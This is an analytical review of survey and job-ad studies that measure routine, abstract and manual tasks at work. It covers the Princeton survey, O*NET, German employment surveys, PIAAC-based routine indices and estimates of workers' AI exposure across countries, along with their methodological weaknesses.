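The United States had no such survey, so *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2019) used 7.8 million employers' job ads from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* instead. It counted words in the ads that matched Spitz-Oener's categories, along with their synonyms.

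Between 1950 and 2000, routine cognitive words fell from 2.0 to 0.9 per 1,000 words of ad text, and routine manual words fell even more steeply. Non-routine analytic words rose from 2.9 to 5.5, and non-routine interactive words from 5.0 to 7.1. In the main analysis, 88% of the overall change took place within job titles, and the other 12% came from shifts between them.

Job ads contain only what an employer chose to mention to attract applicants, so a firm may leave out filing and emphasize teamwork. If these habits changed over 50 years, the word counts would change even if the work did not. But these errors differ from those in the German surveys, where workers answered the questions and the list of tasks got shorter, so the shared finding that analytic and interactive work grew is more convincing. The agreement about routine work is less independent because Atalay and colleagues borrowed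 the German categories, although their main result also held when they matched words to tasks in another way.

Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, came closer to the German approach. They used workers' answers to O*NET's questionnaires from around 2005 and around 2015 for 371 occupations, which employed about 60% of US workers. They split the change in each answer into three parts:

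ΔA = Σ W × ΔA<sub>o</sub> + Σ A<sub>o</sub> × ΔW + Σ ΔA<sub>o</sub> × ΔW

A is the national average of some feature of work, A<sub>o</sub> is its level in one occupation, W is that occupation's share of employment, and Δ means the change from 2005 to 2015. Levels and shares without a Δ are from 2005. The first sum is the change within occupations, the second is the change from some occupations growing faster than others, and the third is the interaction between the two.

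The share of American workers who spent much of their time making repetitive motions rose from 47.9% to 48.7%. Changes within occupations added 1.3 percentage points, the shift toward less repetitive occupations subtracted 0.6, and the interaction between the two added 0.1. Someone who looked only at which occupations were growing would have concluded that work was becoming less repetitive. Over the same decade, the share of workers with a lot of freedom to make decisions fell from 71.5% to 66.8%, again almost entirely because of changes within occupations.

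The change within occupations was larger than the change between them for 222 of the 244 questions. Part of the change within occupations may be due to chance differences between samples, because O*NET usually surveys only 20 to 40 workers per occupation.

Freeman and colleagues also checked whether employment shifted away from occupations that were more automated or repetitive in 2005. The degree of automation accounted for less than 1% of the differences in employment change between occupations, and repetitiveness for even less. This is evidence against forecasts based on repetitiveness alone, but less clearly against the routine hypothesis, because repetitive motions are not necessarily routine in the economists' sense. There was also little change to predict, since employment by occupation in 2005 and 2015 had a correlation of 0.983.

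### Where workers and experts agree

If work varies so much within occupations, experts who rate whole occupations might be getting the tasks wrong, or might just be missing the variety. Storm compared expert ratings with workers' own reports for 27,777 German workers from the 2012 and 2018 survey waves. The ratings came from BERUFENET, the German employment agency's career guidance database. For both sources, Storm measured each type of task as a share of all activities and combined analytic and interactive work as "abstract".

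| Average share of activities | Workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 45% | 44% |
| Routine | 41% | 38% |
| Non-routine manual | 15% | 18% |

Storm's averages of the workers' answers by occupation also followed the experts' ratings closely, with correlations of 0.88 for abstract work and 0.71 for routine work. Workers and experts agreed less on finer categories. Interactive tasks made up 24% of activities according to workers but 15% according to experts.

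The workers' and experts' measures agree on routine work partly because Storm added items to the workers' routine category to match the experts' category more closely. These included frequent use of foreign languages and of software, though few people would call speaking a foreign language routine. Musical instrument makers also ranked as the most routine occupation in the country based on the workers' answers, which suggests that using machines and measuring things is a poor sign of rule-based work.

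Experts also tend to overstate how much of an occupation consists of one type of task. They rated university teaching as 100% abstract and metal production as 95% routine, but in the workers' answers no occupation was more than 81% abstract or 73% routine. The ratings are a weak guide to what an individual worker does. When experts rated an occupation's abstract share 10 percentage points higher, the abstract share of a worker in it was only about 3.6 points higher.

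This affects estimates of what tasks are worth. Using expert ratings alone, Storm found that hourly pay was about 4.6% higher in occupations with a 10-point higher share of abstract tasks. When Storm added each worker's own tasks to the analysis, the part associated with the occupation fell to about 3.2%. Most of the drop, some 28% of the original estimate, arose because workers in abstract occupations also tend to do more abstract work themselves. Across versions of the analysis, expert data overstated the return to an occupation's tasks by 26 to 34%. Because people choose jobs that suit their abilities, these figures don't measure how much a worker's pay would rise if their duties changed.

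The expert ratings, however, explained roughly the same share of wage differences as the workers' answers did.

### The 2024 wave

*The most important facts and questions about the 2024 BIBB/BAuA Employment Survey* (Lück, Hünefeld and Siefer, 2025) describes the newest survey, the eighth in the series. BAuA and BIBB interviewed 20,006 people who worked at least ten hours a week. They interviewed by telephone, as in 2006, 2012 and 2018, so researchers now have four waves over 18 years without the changes in interview method that complicate the earlier waves. The standard file for researchers has 468 variables.

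The interviews took place in 2023 and 2024, soon after AI chatbots came into wide use. This wave is therefore most useful as a baseline for what workers did before generative AI had much time to change their jobs. Each wave uses a new sample, so researchers can use later waves to track how an occupation's tasks have changed since 2024, but not to follow the individual workers who gave these answers.

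## The US survey that asked how much of the day is repetitive

In the summer of 2008, the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative surveyed roughly 2,500 Americans by telephone about what they did at work. The survey gave US researchers individual workers' accounts of their tasks alongside their pay and education, a kind of data German researchers had had since 1979. David Autor, who had worked on the 2003 study of computers and routine work, and the sociologist Michael Handel used the answers to examine how much tasks vary within an occupation and whether that variation is associated with differences in pay.

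Autor and Handel wrote two versions of *Putting Tasks to the Test*, a working paper (2009) and a journal article (2013). They analyzed 928 workers in the working paper and 1,333 in the article, where they also combined the questions into different scales and treated the question about repetitive work quite differently.

### The two questions

Many of the task questions came from an earlier survey that Handel ran between 2004 and 2006. In *Measuring Job Content*, Handel (2008) argued that questions about work should ask about facts and behavior that mean the same to everyone. A survey from the 1970s had asked workers whether they agreed that "My job requires a high level of skill", so each had to decide what counted as skill and which other jobs to compare theirs with. Handel thought O*NET's rating scales were little better. One illustrates levels of estimating skill with examples such as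 judging the size of furniture to be crated or the time needed to evacuate a city, and Handel doubted that a police officer would know which level to mark.

The Princeton survey asked, "How much of your workday involves carrying out short, repetitive tasks?" *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009) reports the answers of all respondents.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
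|---|---|
| Almost all the time | 32.4% |
| More than half the time | 17.2% |
| Less than half the time | 27.3% |
| Almost none of the time | 22.7% |
| Refused or didn't know | 0.5% |

The other question was how often workers faced problems that took at least 30 minutes to solve well. Autor and Handel paraphrase the question and group the answers into daily, weekly and less than weekly.

The first question measures repetition in shares of the day, which mean much the same to everyone, but respondents must decide for themselves what counts as "repetitive". The second has a concrete threshold, but half an hour of thinking doesn't prove that a task lacks rules. A technician can spend an hour on a fixed checklist, and an emergency doctor may solve a hard case in five minutes. The correlation between answers to the two questions was only −0.25, so many people with repetitive days also had long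 problems to solve.

### From 2,513 people to 1,333

The survey firm Westat dialed random telephone numbers between June 5 and July 20, 2008, and called some households up to 15 times. The response rate was 17.9%, which Blinder and Krueger, who helped design the survey, considered normal for this method. Westat weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, education and other characteristics. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, for instance if people with hectic jobs are less likely to answer the phone.

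Autor and Handel round the starting number to 2,500. The exact figure was 2,513, and the exclusions they list add up only from there.

| Whom they left out | Number | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| People not currently working | 238 | 2,275 |
| People outside ages 18 to 64 | 211 | 2,064 |
| No answers on tasks | 35 | 2,029 |
| No answer on education | 6 | 2,023 |
| No wage data | 486 | 1,537 |
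| No usable occupation, or a military or farm job | 36 | 1,501 |
| Only respondent in their occupation | 168 | 1,333 |

The 2009 sample was smaller because Autor and Handel required at least five respondents per occupation, which removed another 405 people.

Nearly a quarter of the workers who remained after earlier exclusions were dropped because their wages were missing. This could distort the wage results if, say, well-paid people with unusual duties were more reluctant to state their pay. The amount of repetitive work reported barely changed, with 49.5% of the final 1,333 workers choosing one of the top two answers, compared with 49.6% of all respondents.

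### Who reported repetitive work

According to the 2009 working paper, 51% of workers spent more than half their time on short, repetitive tasks, and 40% did extended problem-solving every day. The 2013 article gives these figures as 51% and 47% in its text, but as 49.5% and 42.9% in its table. The table's figures are safer to use, since the 51% appears to be carried over from the earlier, smaller sample.

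| Group | More than half the day on short, repetitive tasks | Long problems every day |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| No high school diploma | 69.2% | 30.5% |
| High school only | 64.5% | 27.3% |
| Some college | 56.8% | 44.3% |
| College degree or more | 25.2% | 59.4% |
| Men | 42.5% | 46.2% |
| Women | 57.5% | 39.1% |
| Managers | 15.5% | 72.0% |
| Professionals | 24.1% | 58.9% |
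| Technical and sales | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Clerical | 64.4% | 35.2% |
| Construction and repair | 45.1% | 52.4% |
| Production | 68.2% | 33.6% |
| Transport | 82.1% | 15.9% |
| Service | 69.4% | 27.3% |

The largest difference by education is between workers with and without a college degree. More than half of construction and repair workers faced a problem every day that took a long time to solve, which sets them apart from the other manual trades.

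### How the answers became scales

For the 2013 article, Autor and Handel built three scales to match the categories of the 2003 study:

- Abstract combines the problem-solving question with three others, on the longest document the worker usually reads, the use of high school math or above, and the share of the day spent managing people.
- Routine combines the repetitive-task question with having no face-to-face contact with customers, with suppliers or with trainees.
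- Manual is a single question, on the share of the day spent on physical work such as standing, operating machinery or making things by hand.

The first two scales weight their questions using principal components analysis. The resulting scores account for 41% of the variation in the abstract questions and 56% in the routine ones. All three scales have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a worker who scores 1 is one standard deviation above average.

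The questions about contact came from a part of the survey on moving jobs abroad, and they don't measure whether a task follows rules. A cleaner who works alone at night scores as more routine than one who works among customers, even if both do the same cleaning. On the repetitive-task question alone, service workers ranked second, behind transport workers, and clerks ranked fourth. On the full scale, clerks score 0.57, almost level with transport workers at 0.58, while service workers score only 0.21. This ranking is closer to what economists would expect, but the change happens because clerks see fewer outsiders.

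In the working paper, Autor and Handel combined the questions about repetitive tasks and physical work in a scale called "Things", next to "Data" and "People". Because there was no separate routine scale, the wage results for repetitive work can't be separated from those for physical work.

Education, experience, sex, race and language together explained 16% of the variation in routine scores. Adding 240 indicators for occupation raised this to 49%. Some of that increase is due to chance, because 240 random indicators would fit roughly 18% of the variation among 1,333 people. At least half of the variation therefore remained among similar people in the same occupation, though this includes any mistakes in their answers.

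Some of the differences within occupations were systematic, and an occupation-level measure would miss them. Women scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than men with similar education and experience, and still 0.15 higher when Autor and Handel compared people in the same occupation. The gap between college and high school graduates shrank from 0.56 to 0.20. Workers who took the interview in Spanish scored 0.54 higher in both comparisons, so occupation explained none of that difference.

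### What workers understood by "repetitive"

In 2009, Autor and Handel checked the repetitive-task question by comparing workers' answers with O*NET's ratings of the same occupations. They built two scales from the O*NET ratings. The routine manual scale covered repetitive motions and keeping pace with a machine. The routine cognitive scale covered recording and processing information, clerical knowledge, and repetitive activities such as key entry or checking a ledger.

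Workers who reported more repetition tended to be in occupations that scored higher on O*NET's routine manual scale but lower on its routine cognitive scale. The correlations were 0.36 and −0.22, respectively, or 0.58 and −0.34 with answers averaged by occupation. If the question had captured both kinds of routine work, both correlations should have been positive.

In the 2009 sample, 63% of transport workers said they did short, repetitive tasks almost all the time, compared with 47% of clerical workers. By the economists' definition of routine, the clerical share should be higher. Autor and Handel concluded that many respondents had counted work that was "mundane or potentially tedious", such as driving or serving customers. They called this a probable flaw in the question, which did not mention rules or machines.

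The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, and the negative correlation is the weaker part of it. Managers and professionals rarely report repetitive days, but they scored well above average on the routine cognitive scale because they too record and process a lot of information. So some of the −0.22 correlation probably reflects a poor O*NET scale and would have appeared even if every respondent had understood the question as intended.

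The contrast between drivers and clerks is more convincing because it doesn't depend on O*NET. It isn't conclusive, though, since the government's transport category also includes people who load and move goods, and some of their work may well follow fixed rules. The best check would have been to ask a few dozen drivers what they meant by their answers. Westat did this for a different question, on whether a job could be done from somewhere else. It asked 197 respondents to explain their answers, and Blinder and Krueger judged 11.7% of the explanations inconsistent with the answer given.

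The 2013 article omits the warning about the wording. In it, Autor and Handel compared their new routine scale with a different O*NET scale and found correlations of 0.33 for individual workers and 0.48 for occupation averages. They considered this reasonable support for the measure, although the occupation-average correlations for abstract and manual tasks were higher, at 0.63 to 0.65. The O*NET scale used for the routine comparison adds mental and physical items together, so the comparison could not have revealed that the two kinds of item worked in opposite directions. The puzzle about drivers and clerks had also grown, with 65% of transport workers and 43% of clerks in the larger sample reporting repetitive tasks almost all the time.

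The wording can also mislead people who use the data for other purposes. Blinder and Krueger treated anyone who gave one of the top two answers as having a "routinizable" job, and expected such jobs to be easier to move abroad. But by workers' own assessments, 18% of the routinizable jobs could move, compared with 32% of the rest. Professional coders found essentially no difference between the two groups. These results surprised Blinder and Krueger, but they are less surprising if the repetitive group contains many drivers and waiters, who have to be where the vehicle or the customer is.

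### Tasks and pay

The wage analysis is partly another check on the answers. Industrial psychologists tend to treat differences in the tasks reported by people in the same occupation as measurement error. Purely random errors wouldn't predict pay, so a link between tasks and pay within occupations would suggest that the differences are real.

Autor and Handel found such a link for two of their three scales. The table, based on their 2013 article, gives the approximate difference in hourly pay between workers whose scores are one standard deviation apart.

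| Workers compared | Abstract | Routine | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | +20% | −10% | −19% |
| Similar education and background | +12% | −3% | −11% |
| Same occupation | +7% | −3% | −15% |
| Same occupation, education and background | +7% | −1% | −11% |

The routine figures in the last three rows are too small to distinguish from zero. The other two scales predicted pay even among people with the same occupation and similar schooling. They still did so when Autor and Handel added occupation averages from both the Princeton survey and O*NET, so individual answers contain information that the averages omit. Later researchers repeated the wage comparison in other countries with PIAAC, the OECD's adult skills survey.

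However, tasks explain little additional variation in wages once occupation is known. The three task scales alone accounted for 30% of the variation, and occupation alone for 61%. Together they accounted for 64%.

Blinder and Krueger reported a much larger pay penalty for repetitive work from the same survey. After allowing for education, experience, union membership and several other factors, they estimated that routinizable jobs paid about 16 to 17% less than others. But they did not allow for physical work or problem-solving. People with repetitive jobs are often on their feet or handling things (the two questions had a correlation of 0.40), so physical work may account for much of the penalty.

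The link between workers' answers and their pay within occupations may have another explanation. A confident person might describe an ordinary job as full of difficult problems and also be good at getting a raise, in which case the answers would predict pay without accurately describing the work. Autor and Handel say they can't rule this out, but they doubt it is the main reason.

The Princeton survey and O*NET both have a manual scale, but the two measure different things. Workers with higher manual scores in the Princeton survey earned less, while those in occupations with higher O*NET manual scores earned slightly more, other task scores being equal. O*NET's scale covers dexterity, spatial orientation and the operation of vehicles and equipment, whereas the Princeton question includes standing.

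### Why the wage gaps are not prices

The table links each extra unit of abstract work to 7% higher pay and each extra unit of physical work to 11% lower pay. Autor and Handel argue that these figures should not be read as the prices of those tasks, using a model of self-selection that goes back to the economist A. D. Roy in 1951.

In the model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks that nobody can take apart. A flight attendant has to deal with passengers and also do the physical work. Each occupation rewards each ability at its own rate, so a worker's wage in occupation j is

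ln w = a<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>j1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>j2</sub>s<sub>2</sub> + u

where ln w is the logarithm of the wage, a<sub>j</sub> is the occupation's base pay, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the worker's abilities at two tasks, and b<sub>j1</sub> and b<sub>j2</sub> are what that occupation pays for them. The term u covers everything else about the worker. People compare occupations and choose the one where they would earn most.

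In an invented example with pay in dollars an hour instead of logarithms, moving furniture pays 10 + 3 × physical ability + 1 × analytical ability. Office work pays 12 + 1 × physical ability + 4 × analytical ability.

| Worker | Physical ability | Analytical ability | Pay as a mover | Pay in the office | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | $17 | $29 | Office |
| B | 4 | 1 | $23 | $20 | Mover |
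| C | 5 | 1 | $26 | $21 | Mover |

Physical ability raises pay in both jobs. Yet the least physically able worker earns the most, because physically able people chose the job that rewards strength more, and that job pays little for analysis. A researcher who saw only the jobs people chose could conclude that physical work lowers pay. Including analytical ability in the calculation helps but may not solve the problem, because a standard wage analysis estimates one reward for each task, and here the rewards differ by job.

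The −11% for manual work therefore does not mean that a worker would earn more by giving up the physical part of the job. It also does not show what would happen to wages if a machine took over that part, because people would reconsider which occupation suited them and the rewards themselves could change. In addition, the model is about how good people are at tasks, while the survey mostly recorded how much or how often they did them.

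Autor and Handel tested two implications of the model. The first is that no occupation can offer both lower base pay and a lower reward for every task than another, because all its workers would leave for the better one. Base pay and the rewards for tasks should therefore not all rise together across occupations. Autor and Handel estimated them separately for 91 occupations and compared them in pairs. Three of the six relationships were negative, one of them clearly.

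This test is easy to pass. By their own calculation, luck alone would produce at least one clearly negative result about 14% of the time. Half of the occupations had eight or fewer respondents, so the estimates for those occupations were rough. The working paper's summary called the prediction "strongly supported", while the 2013 article reports only "qualified" support.

The second implication is that people should sort themselves into occupations that reward what they are good at. If they do, a given task should raise wages more, or at least lower them less, in occupations where everyone does a lot of it. Routine work fit this prediction. In an occupation with an average routine score, a worker who scored one standard deviation higher than a colleague earned about 6% less, but this gap disappeared in occupations that scored one standard deviation above average. The pattern was about half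 as strong once Autor and Handel accounted for education and background, and they found nothing similar for abstract tasks.

All of these results are about wages. Autor and Handel did not test whether people in routine jobs were more likely to lose them, and they couldn't have, because they interviewed each worker once, excluded everyone without a job and had no measure of the technology employers had installed. Repetitive jobs might pay less simply because people can learn them quickly, rather than because of automation. Blinder and Krueger did look at layoffs in the same survey, but they tested whether jobs that could move abroad were less secure, and they found no systematic effect.

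## The OECD adult skills survey and its rival definitions of routine work

PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, asks workers in dozens of countries what they do at work, whereas the Princeton survey covered one country. Interviewers also test people's literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. The first cycle ran in three waves between 2011 and 2018, and the second ran in 2022 and 2023. The first typically included around 5,000 people aged 16 to 65 in each country.

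PIAAC doesn't ask about short, repetitive tasks or whether a task follows rules, so researchers have to infer routine work from other answers. They disagree about which answers to use, and the same worker can fall at opposite ends of the scale depending on the choice.

### What PIAAC asks about work

Most of the task questions begin with "how often". Lewandowski (2017), in *Global distribution of non routine work*, lists the five possible answers, which amount to never, less than monthly, monthly, weekly and daily. Because daily is the highest answer, a manager who fills in one form each morning and a clerk who fills in 200 both answer "every day".

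The survey has one question about simple problems and another about complex problems that take at least 30 minutes to solve. The second is close to the Princeton question, but PIAAC's wording adds that the 30 minutes includes only time spent thinking of a solution. A technician who spends an hour working through a fixed checklist should therefore not count that hour.

In other questions, workers rate how far they can choose or change the order of their tasks, how they do the work, and how fast they work, on a scale from "not at all" to "to a very high extent".

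A group of outside experts revised the questionnaire for the second cycle, according to the OECD's *The background questionnaire of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*. The OECD's *Annex A. Indicators of skills use at work in PIAAC* sets the old and new questions side by side, and these are the ones that matter most for measuring routine work:

| Subject | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Complex problems | At least 30 minutes to find a good solution | Same |
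| Freedom over order, manner and speed of tasks | Three questions | Same |
| Planning own activities, organizing own time | Two questions | Same |
| Professional reading | Separate questions on journals and books | One question for both |
| E-mail | Using e-mail | Communicating by e-mail, social networks or internet calls |
| Spreadsheets | Using spreadsheet software | Creating or editing documents, spreadsheets or presentations |

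Researchers can therefore compare autonomy and problem-solving across the two cycles fairly safely. Comparing reading and computer use is riskier, because more people will give higher answers to a broader question even if their work hasn't changed.

### Routine as a lack of freedom

The OECD's Routine Intensity Indicator uses only questions about autonomy. Marcolin, Miroudot and Squicciarini, the OECD researchers who devised it, explain the reasoning in *Routine jobs, employment and technological innovation in global value chains*. If someone can specify a job's tasks in advance, the worker has little left to decide. The indicator is a weighted sum of four answers:

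RII = w<sub>1</sub> × order + w<sub>2</sub> × manner + w<sub>3</sub> × planning + w<sub>4</sub> × time

The first two terms measure how little freedom workers have over the order of their tasks and over what they do or how they do it. The others measure how rarely they plan their own activities and organize their own time. Answers are scored from 1 to 5, where 5 means the least freedom, and the weights come from principal components analysis. Other plausible weights gave similar results, with correlations above 0.8.

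The researchers applied this to 105,526 people in 22 countries. They took the median score in each occupation, ranked the occupations within each country and divided the ranking into quarters. Slides by Marcolin, Miroudot and Squicciarini (2017), *Routine jobs and technological innovation in global value chains*, give examples from each quarter.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Non-routine | Chief executives, authors and journalists |
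| Low routine | Secondary school teachers, hairdressers |
| Medium routine | Shop salespeople, machinery mechanics |
| High routine | Assemblers, bank tellers, food preparation assistants |

In 2012, 46% of workers across 20 OECD countries were in non-routine (18%) or low-routine (28%) occupations, according to *The Routine Content Of Occupations*, the OECD paper that introduced the indicator. The indicator is designed to put about a quarter of occupations in each group, so the 46% means only that the less routine half of occupations employed slightly less than half of all workers. If every employer in a country tightened supervision equally, the ranking of occupations and the 46% could both stay the same. The indicator also uses the median of workers' answers in each occupation, which turns individual answers back into an occupation-level measure.

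The resulting order is quite different from the one economists had been using. Across broader occupations, its rank correlation with an earlier European ranking based on the US job dictionary was only 0.45. Office clerks moved from highly routine to low routine, and drivers moved from non-routine to highly routine. Drivers had also stood out in the Princeton survey. Both results may reflect drivers' fixed routes and schedules, which don't make the driving itself routine.

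### Copying the Princeton scales

Other researchers kept the three scales that Autor and Handel had built from the Princeton data and looked for similar questions in PIAAC. Some of the questions they chose were only loose substitutes. For example, Sebastian's *How can the task approach be measured* replaced the share of the day spent managing people with questions on how often workers persuade others and negotiate.

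The routine scale was the hardest to copy. *Tasks, occupations and wages in OECD countries* (Agasisti, Johnes and Paccagnella, 2020) uses five questions, which cover workers' freedom to choose the order, manner, speed and hours of their work, and how often they read directions or instructions. None of these was in the Princeton scale, which combined repetitive tasks with a lack of face-to-face contact. The new scale has the same name and place in the analysis, but what it measures is much closer to the OECD indicator. The question on working hours is an especially weak sign of routine work, because a receptionist and an emergency surgeon may both have fixed shifts, regardless of whether a computer could follow the rules of their work.

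Agasisti and colleagues used the scales to repeat Autor and Handel's wage study with more than 65,000 workers in 20 countries. Tasks again predicted pay both between and within occupations. In the vast majority of countries, the results were consistent with people choosing jobs that reward their abilities. This test was stricter than the American one because PIAAC's literacy test let the researchers compare workers with similar measured skills as well as similar schooling.

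De La Rica and Gortazar (2015), in *Differences in Job De-Routinization in OECD countries*, also followed the American approach and compared 22 countries. Work was least routine in northern Europe and the English-speaking countries and most routine in southern and eastern Europe. Differences in computer use statistically accounted for 41% of the gaps between countries, or 25% when the researchers compared similar workers. They had only one survey per country, so they could not observe work becoming less routine in any country, although they describe the gaps as stages of "de-routinization".

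### Choosing questions to match O*NET

Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Technology, skills, and globalisation*, chose the combination of PIAAC questions and cut-offs whose averages for US occupations came closest to established O*NET measures. They used only questions that also appear in STEP, a mostly yes-or-no World Bank survey of urban workers in poorer countries. Together with a similar Chinese survey, PIAAC and STEP covered 47 countries.

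The search produced three sets of yes-or-no items:

- Routine cognitive: being unable to change the order of tasks, filling in forms at least once a month, and never giving presentations.
- Non-routine analytical: solving complex problems, reading news at least once a month, reading professional journals at least once a month, and doing any programming.
- Non-routine interpersonal: supervising others, and giving any presentations.

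The index of routine task intensity is then

RTI = ln(routine) − ln((analytical + interpersonal) ÷ 2)

Manual work is missing because PIAAC and STEP share only one question about physical tasks, and that question can't distinguish routine from non-routine manual work.

The match with O*NET was good for analytical tasks, with a correlation of 0.77 across US occupations, but weaker for routine cognitive tasks, at 0.55. The routine cognitive items also have little to do with rules. Giving no presentations counts as routine because people in occupations that O*NET rates as routine rarely give any. The same answer also lowers the interpersonal score, so it counts twice in the index.

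A hypothetical bookkeeper who runs a small firm's payroll unsupervised shows how far this measure can differ from the OECD indicator.

| Question | Bookkeeper's answer | OECD indicator | Lewandowski measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose order of tasks | To a very high extent | 1 | Routine: no |
| Choose how to work | To a high extent | 2 | Not used |
| Plan own activities | Every day | 1 | Not used |
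| Organize own time | Every day | 1 | Not used |
| Fill in forms | Every day | Not used | Routine: yes |
| Give presentations | Never | Not used | Routine: yes; interpersonal: no |
| Supervise others | No | Not used | Interpersonal: no |
| Complex problems, news, journals, programming | Never | Not used | Analytical: no to all four |

With equal weights, the OECD score is (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.25, close to the minimum of 1, so the job is hardly routine by this measure.

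A simple version of the other measure takes the share of "yes" answers in each set and adds 0.1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. (The real version standardizes the scores first.) The bookkeeper scores 0.77 for routine work and 0.1 for each kind of non-routine work, so RTI is ln(0.77 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.04. The highest possible value is 2.40, so by this measure the job is among the most routine.

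The second result is closer to the economists' definition, since bookkeeping is one of their standard examples of routine work. But it is fragile, because RTI would drop from 2.04 to 1.23 if the bookkeeper did the same payroll work and began reading a professional journal once a month.

### Routine work in richer and poorer countries

Studies that apply US job descriptions to the whole world assume that a manager in Ghana does the same things as a manager in Ohio. Workers' answers are strong evidence against this assumption. Lewandowski and colleagues found that the survey-based ranking of occupations correlated at 0.7 to 0.8 with the O*NET ranking in the richest countries, but only at 0.4 to 0.5 in the poorest.

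On average, people with the same job title do more routine work in poorer countries. The pattern is clearest for managers, professionals and technicians, and it also holds for sales and service workers. But for craft workers and machine operators, work is most routine in middle-income countries. For clerks and people in elementary jobs such as cleaning, how routine the work is has no link with national income.

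Technology seems to be the main reason routine intensity differs between countries. Lewandowski and colleagues attributed 41% of the variation to the share of workers in each industry who used a computer, and 28% to education, literacy, age and sex. Participation in international supply chains added 12%, mostly because workers in poorer countries do the more routine parts of production. Differences in the mix of industries partly offset these factors, and about 42% of the variation remained unexplained. The gap in computer use between the United States and urban China corresponded to about 40% of their gap in routine intensity. These are associations at one point in time, and companies may also buy computers because their staff already do analytical work.

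*Global divergence in the de-routinization of jobs* (2022) extended the comparison to 87 countries with about three quarters of the world's employment. It too found large gaps within occupations and attributed them mainly to technology.

Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2022), in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum*, doubted that PIAAC and STEP answers were comparable enough for this. Converting PIAAC's five possible answers to yes or no requires an arbitrary cut-off. An average of 38% of people in STEP, and 63% in Ghana, did not answer the reading questions, compared with less than 1% in PIAAC. The questions about computer use were identical in both surveys, and nearly everyone answered them.

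So they used computer use as a bridge. In the 33 PIAAC countries, they estimated for each occupation how a task score changes with computer use:

task score = α + β × computer use

They then used the same equation to predict task scores in nine STEP countries from the computer use reported there. They repeated this for seven groups of tasks and combined the results into the five categories of the 2003 US study.

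This method also showed that the same occupation involved more routine work in poorer countries, especially for managers, professionals and technicians. These differences within occupations explained more of the gap between countries than differences in which occupations people had. The method's drawback is that the poorest countries' scores depend entirely on computer use, so it will tend to predict less non-routine work where workers use computers less, whatever they told interviewers about their tasks. This is less worrying because Caunedo and colleagues checked the predictions against the STEP answers and found strong correlations for every group of tasks except work with the hands.

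The two teams disagree about routine tasks alone. Caunedo and colleagues found that they decline steadily as countries get richer, while Lewandowski and colleagues found the most routine cognitive work in middle-income countries, especially in central and eastern Europe. Both found less non-routine work in poorer countries. Since RTI is a ratio, a country can have a high value simply because few people there supervise, program or read journals. Caunedo and colleagues concluded that this lack of non-routine work contributes at least as much to poorer countries' higher RTI as having more routine tasks does.

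### AI exposure in 108 countries

Economists have also used PIAAC answers to estimate how many jobs are at risk of automation, and more recently how exposed workers are to AI. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages*, adapted an index from 2021 by Edward Felten and coauthors, who had rated how closely ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, relate to 52 human abilities in O*NET. PIAAC doesn't ask about these abilities, so the researchers estimated them:

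1. Using US data, they calculated how answers to 18 PIAAC questions predict the importance of each ability in a worker's occupation.
2. They kept 35 abilities and used between three and eight questions to predict each.
3. They applied the US equations to workers' answers in 53 countries and weighted each ability by its exposure to AI.
4. For 55 countries without a survey, they predicted each occupation's exposure from national characteristics, including how ready the country was for new technology.

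In the United States, the new scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Felten's across occupations, and correlated just as strongly with the 2023 scores for language models. Workers in low-income countries were about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than those in high-income countries. Differences in tasks within occupations accounted for 78% of the variation between countries, and differences in the mix of occupations accounted for the other 22%. Earlier studies that gave an occupation the same score in every country therefore probably overstated exposure in poorer countries.

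The main assumption is that the American link between answers and abilities holds everywhere. This is a strong assumption, because the equations use whatever answers happen to predict an ability in the United States. The equation for physical strength, for instance, uses eight answers, including those about e-mail, filling in forms and giving presentations, but not the one about physical work. That is reasonable where nearly all office workers use e-mail, but in a country where many offices still run on paper, the same equation could misclassify a clerk as a manual worker and underestimate the clerk's exposure.

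The scores for the 55 countries without surveys depend on a second assumption, that occupations there resemble those in surveyed countries with similar characteristics. These scores contain no information from the countries' own workers.

Lewandowski and colleagues also report that exposure rose in high-income countries between the two PIAAC cycles, mainly because tasks changed within occupations. An increase is plausible, but some of it may come from a change in the survey's wording. The second cycle widened the question about e-mail, which helps to predict almost all of the abilities, to include social networks and internet calls.

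### Does low autonomy mean codifiable work?

All of these measures use autonomy to some extent, and the OECD indicator uses only autonomy. A home carer whose agency decides which clients to visit, in what order and for how long might report having very little say over the order or manner of the work (4 points each) and never planning activities or organizing time (5 points each). The carer would score 4.5 on the OECD indicator, which is much more routine than the bookkeeper's 1.25. Yet helping a frightened person with dementia out of bed takes constant adjustment that nobody can fully write down, while most of a payroll follows fixed formulas.

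Marcolin and colleagues acknowledge that PIAAC has no question on whether tasks are codifiable, and that home carers and security guards count as highly routine even though machines are unlikely to replace them. For this reason, they treat routine work and automation as separate ideas. But other researchers usually want a routine measure because they expect it to predict automation.

The indicator depends on the claim that work with little room for choice is codifiable. The argument for it is that codifiable work leaves little room for choice, but the claim wouldn't follow even if that were always true, because employers restrict autonomy for many other reasons, including safety, clients' schedules and distrust of their staff. Nor does codifiable work always leave little room for choice. As the bookkeeper shows, someone can be free to decide when and how to do work that a computer could do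 from start to finish.

The OECD sample includes self-employed people, which makes the results even harder to interpret. Mixed crop and animal farmers came out as non-routine. Some of their tasks surely are, but farmers who own their farms would report a lot of freedom even if they only did repetitive work, such as sorting eggs by size.

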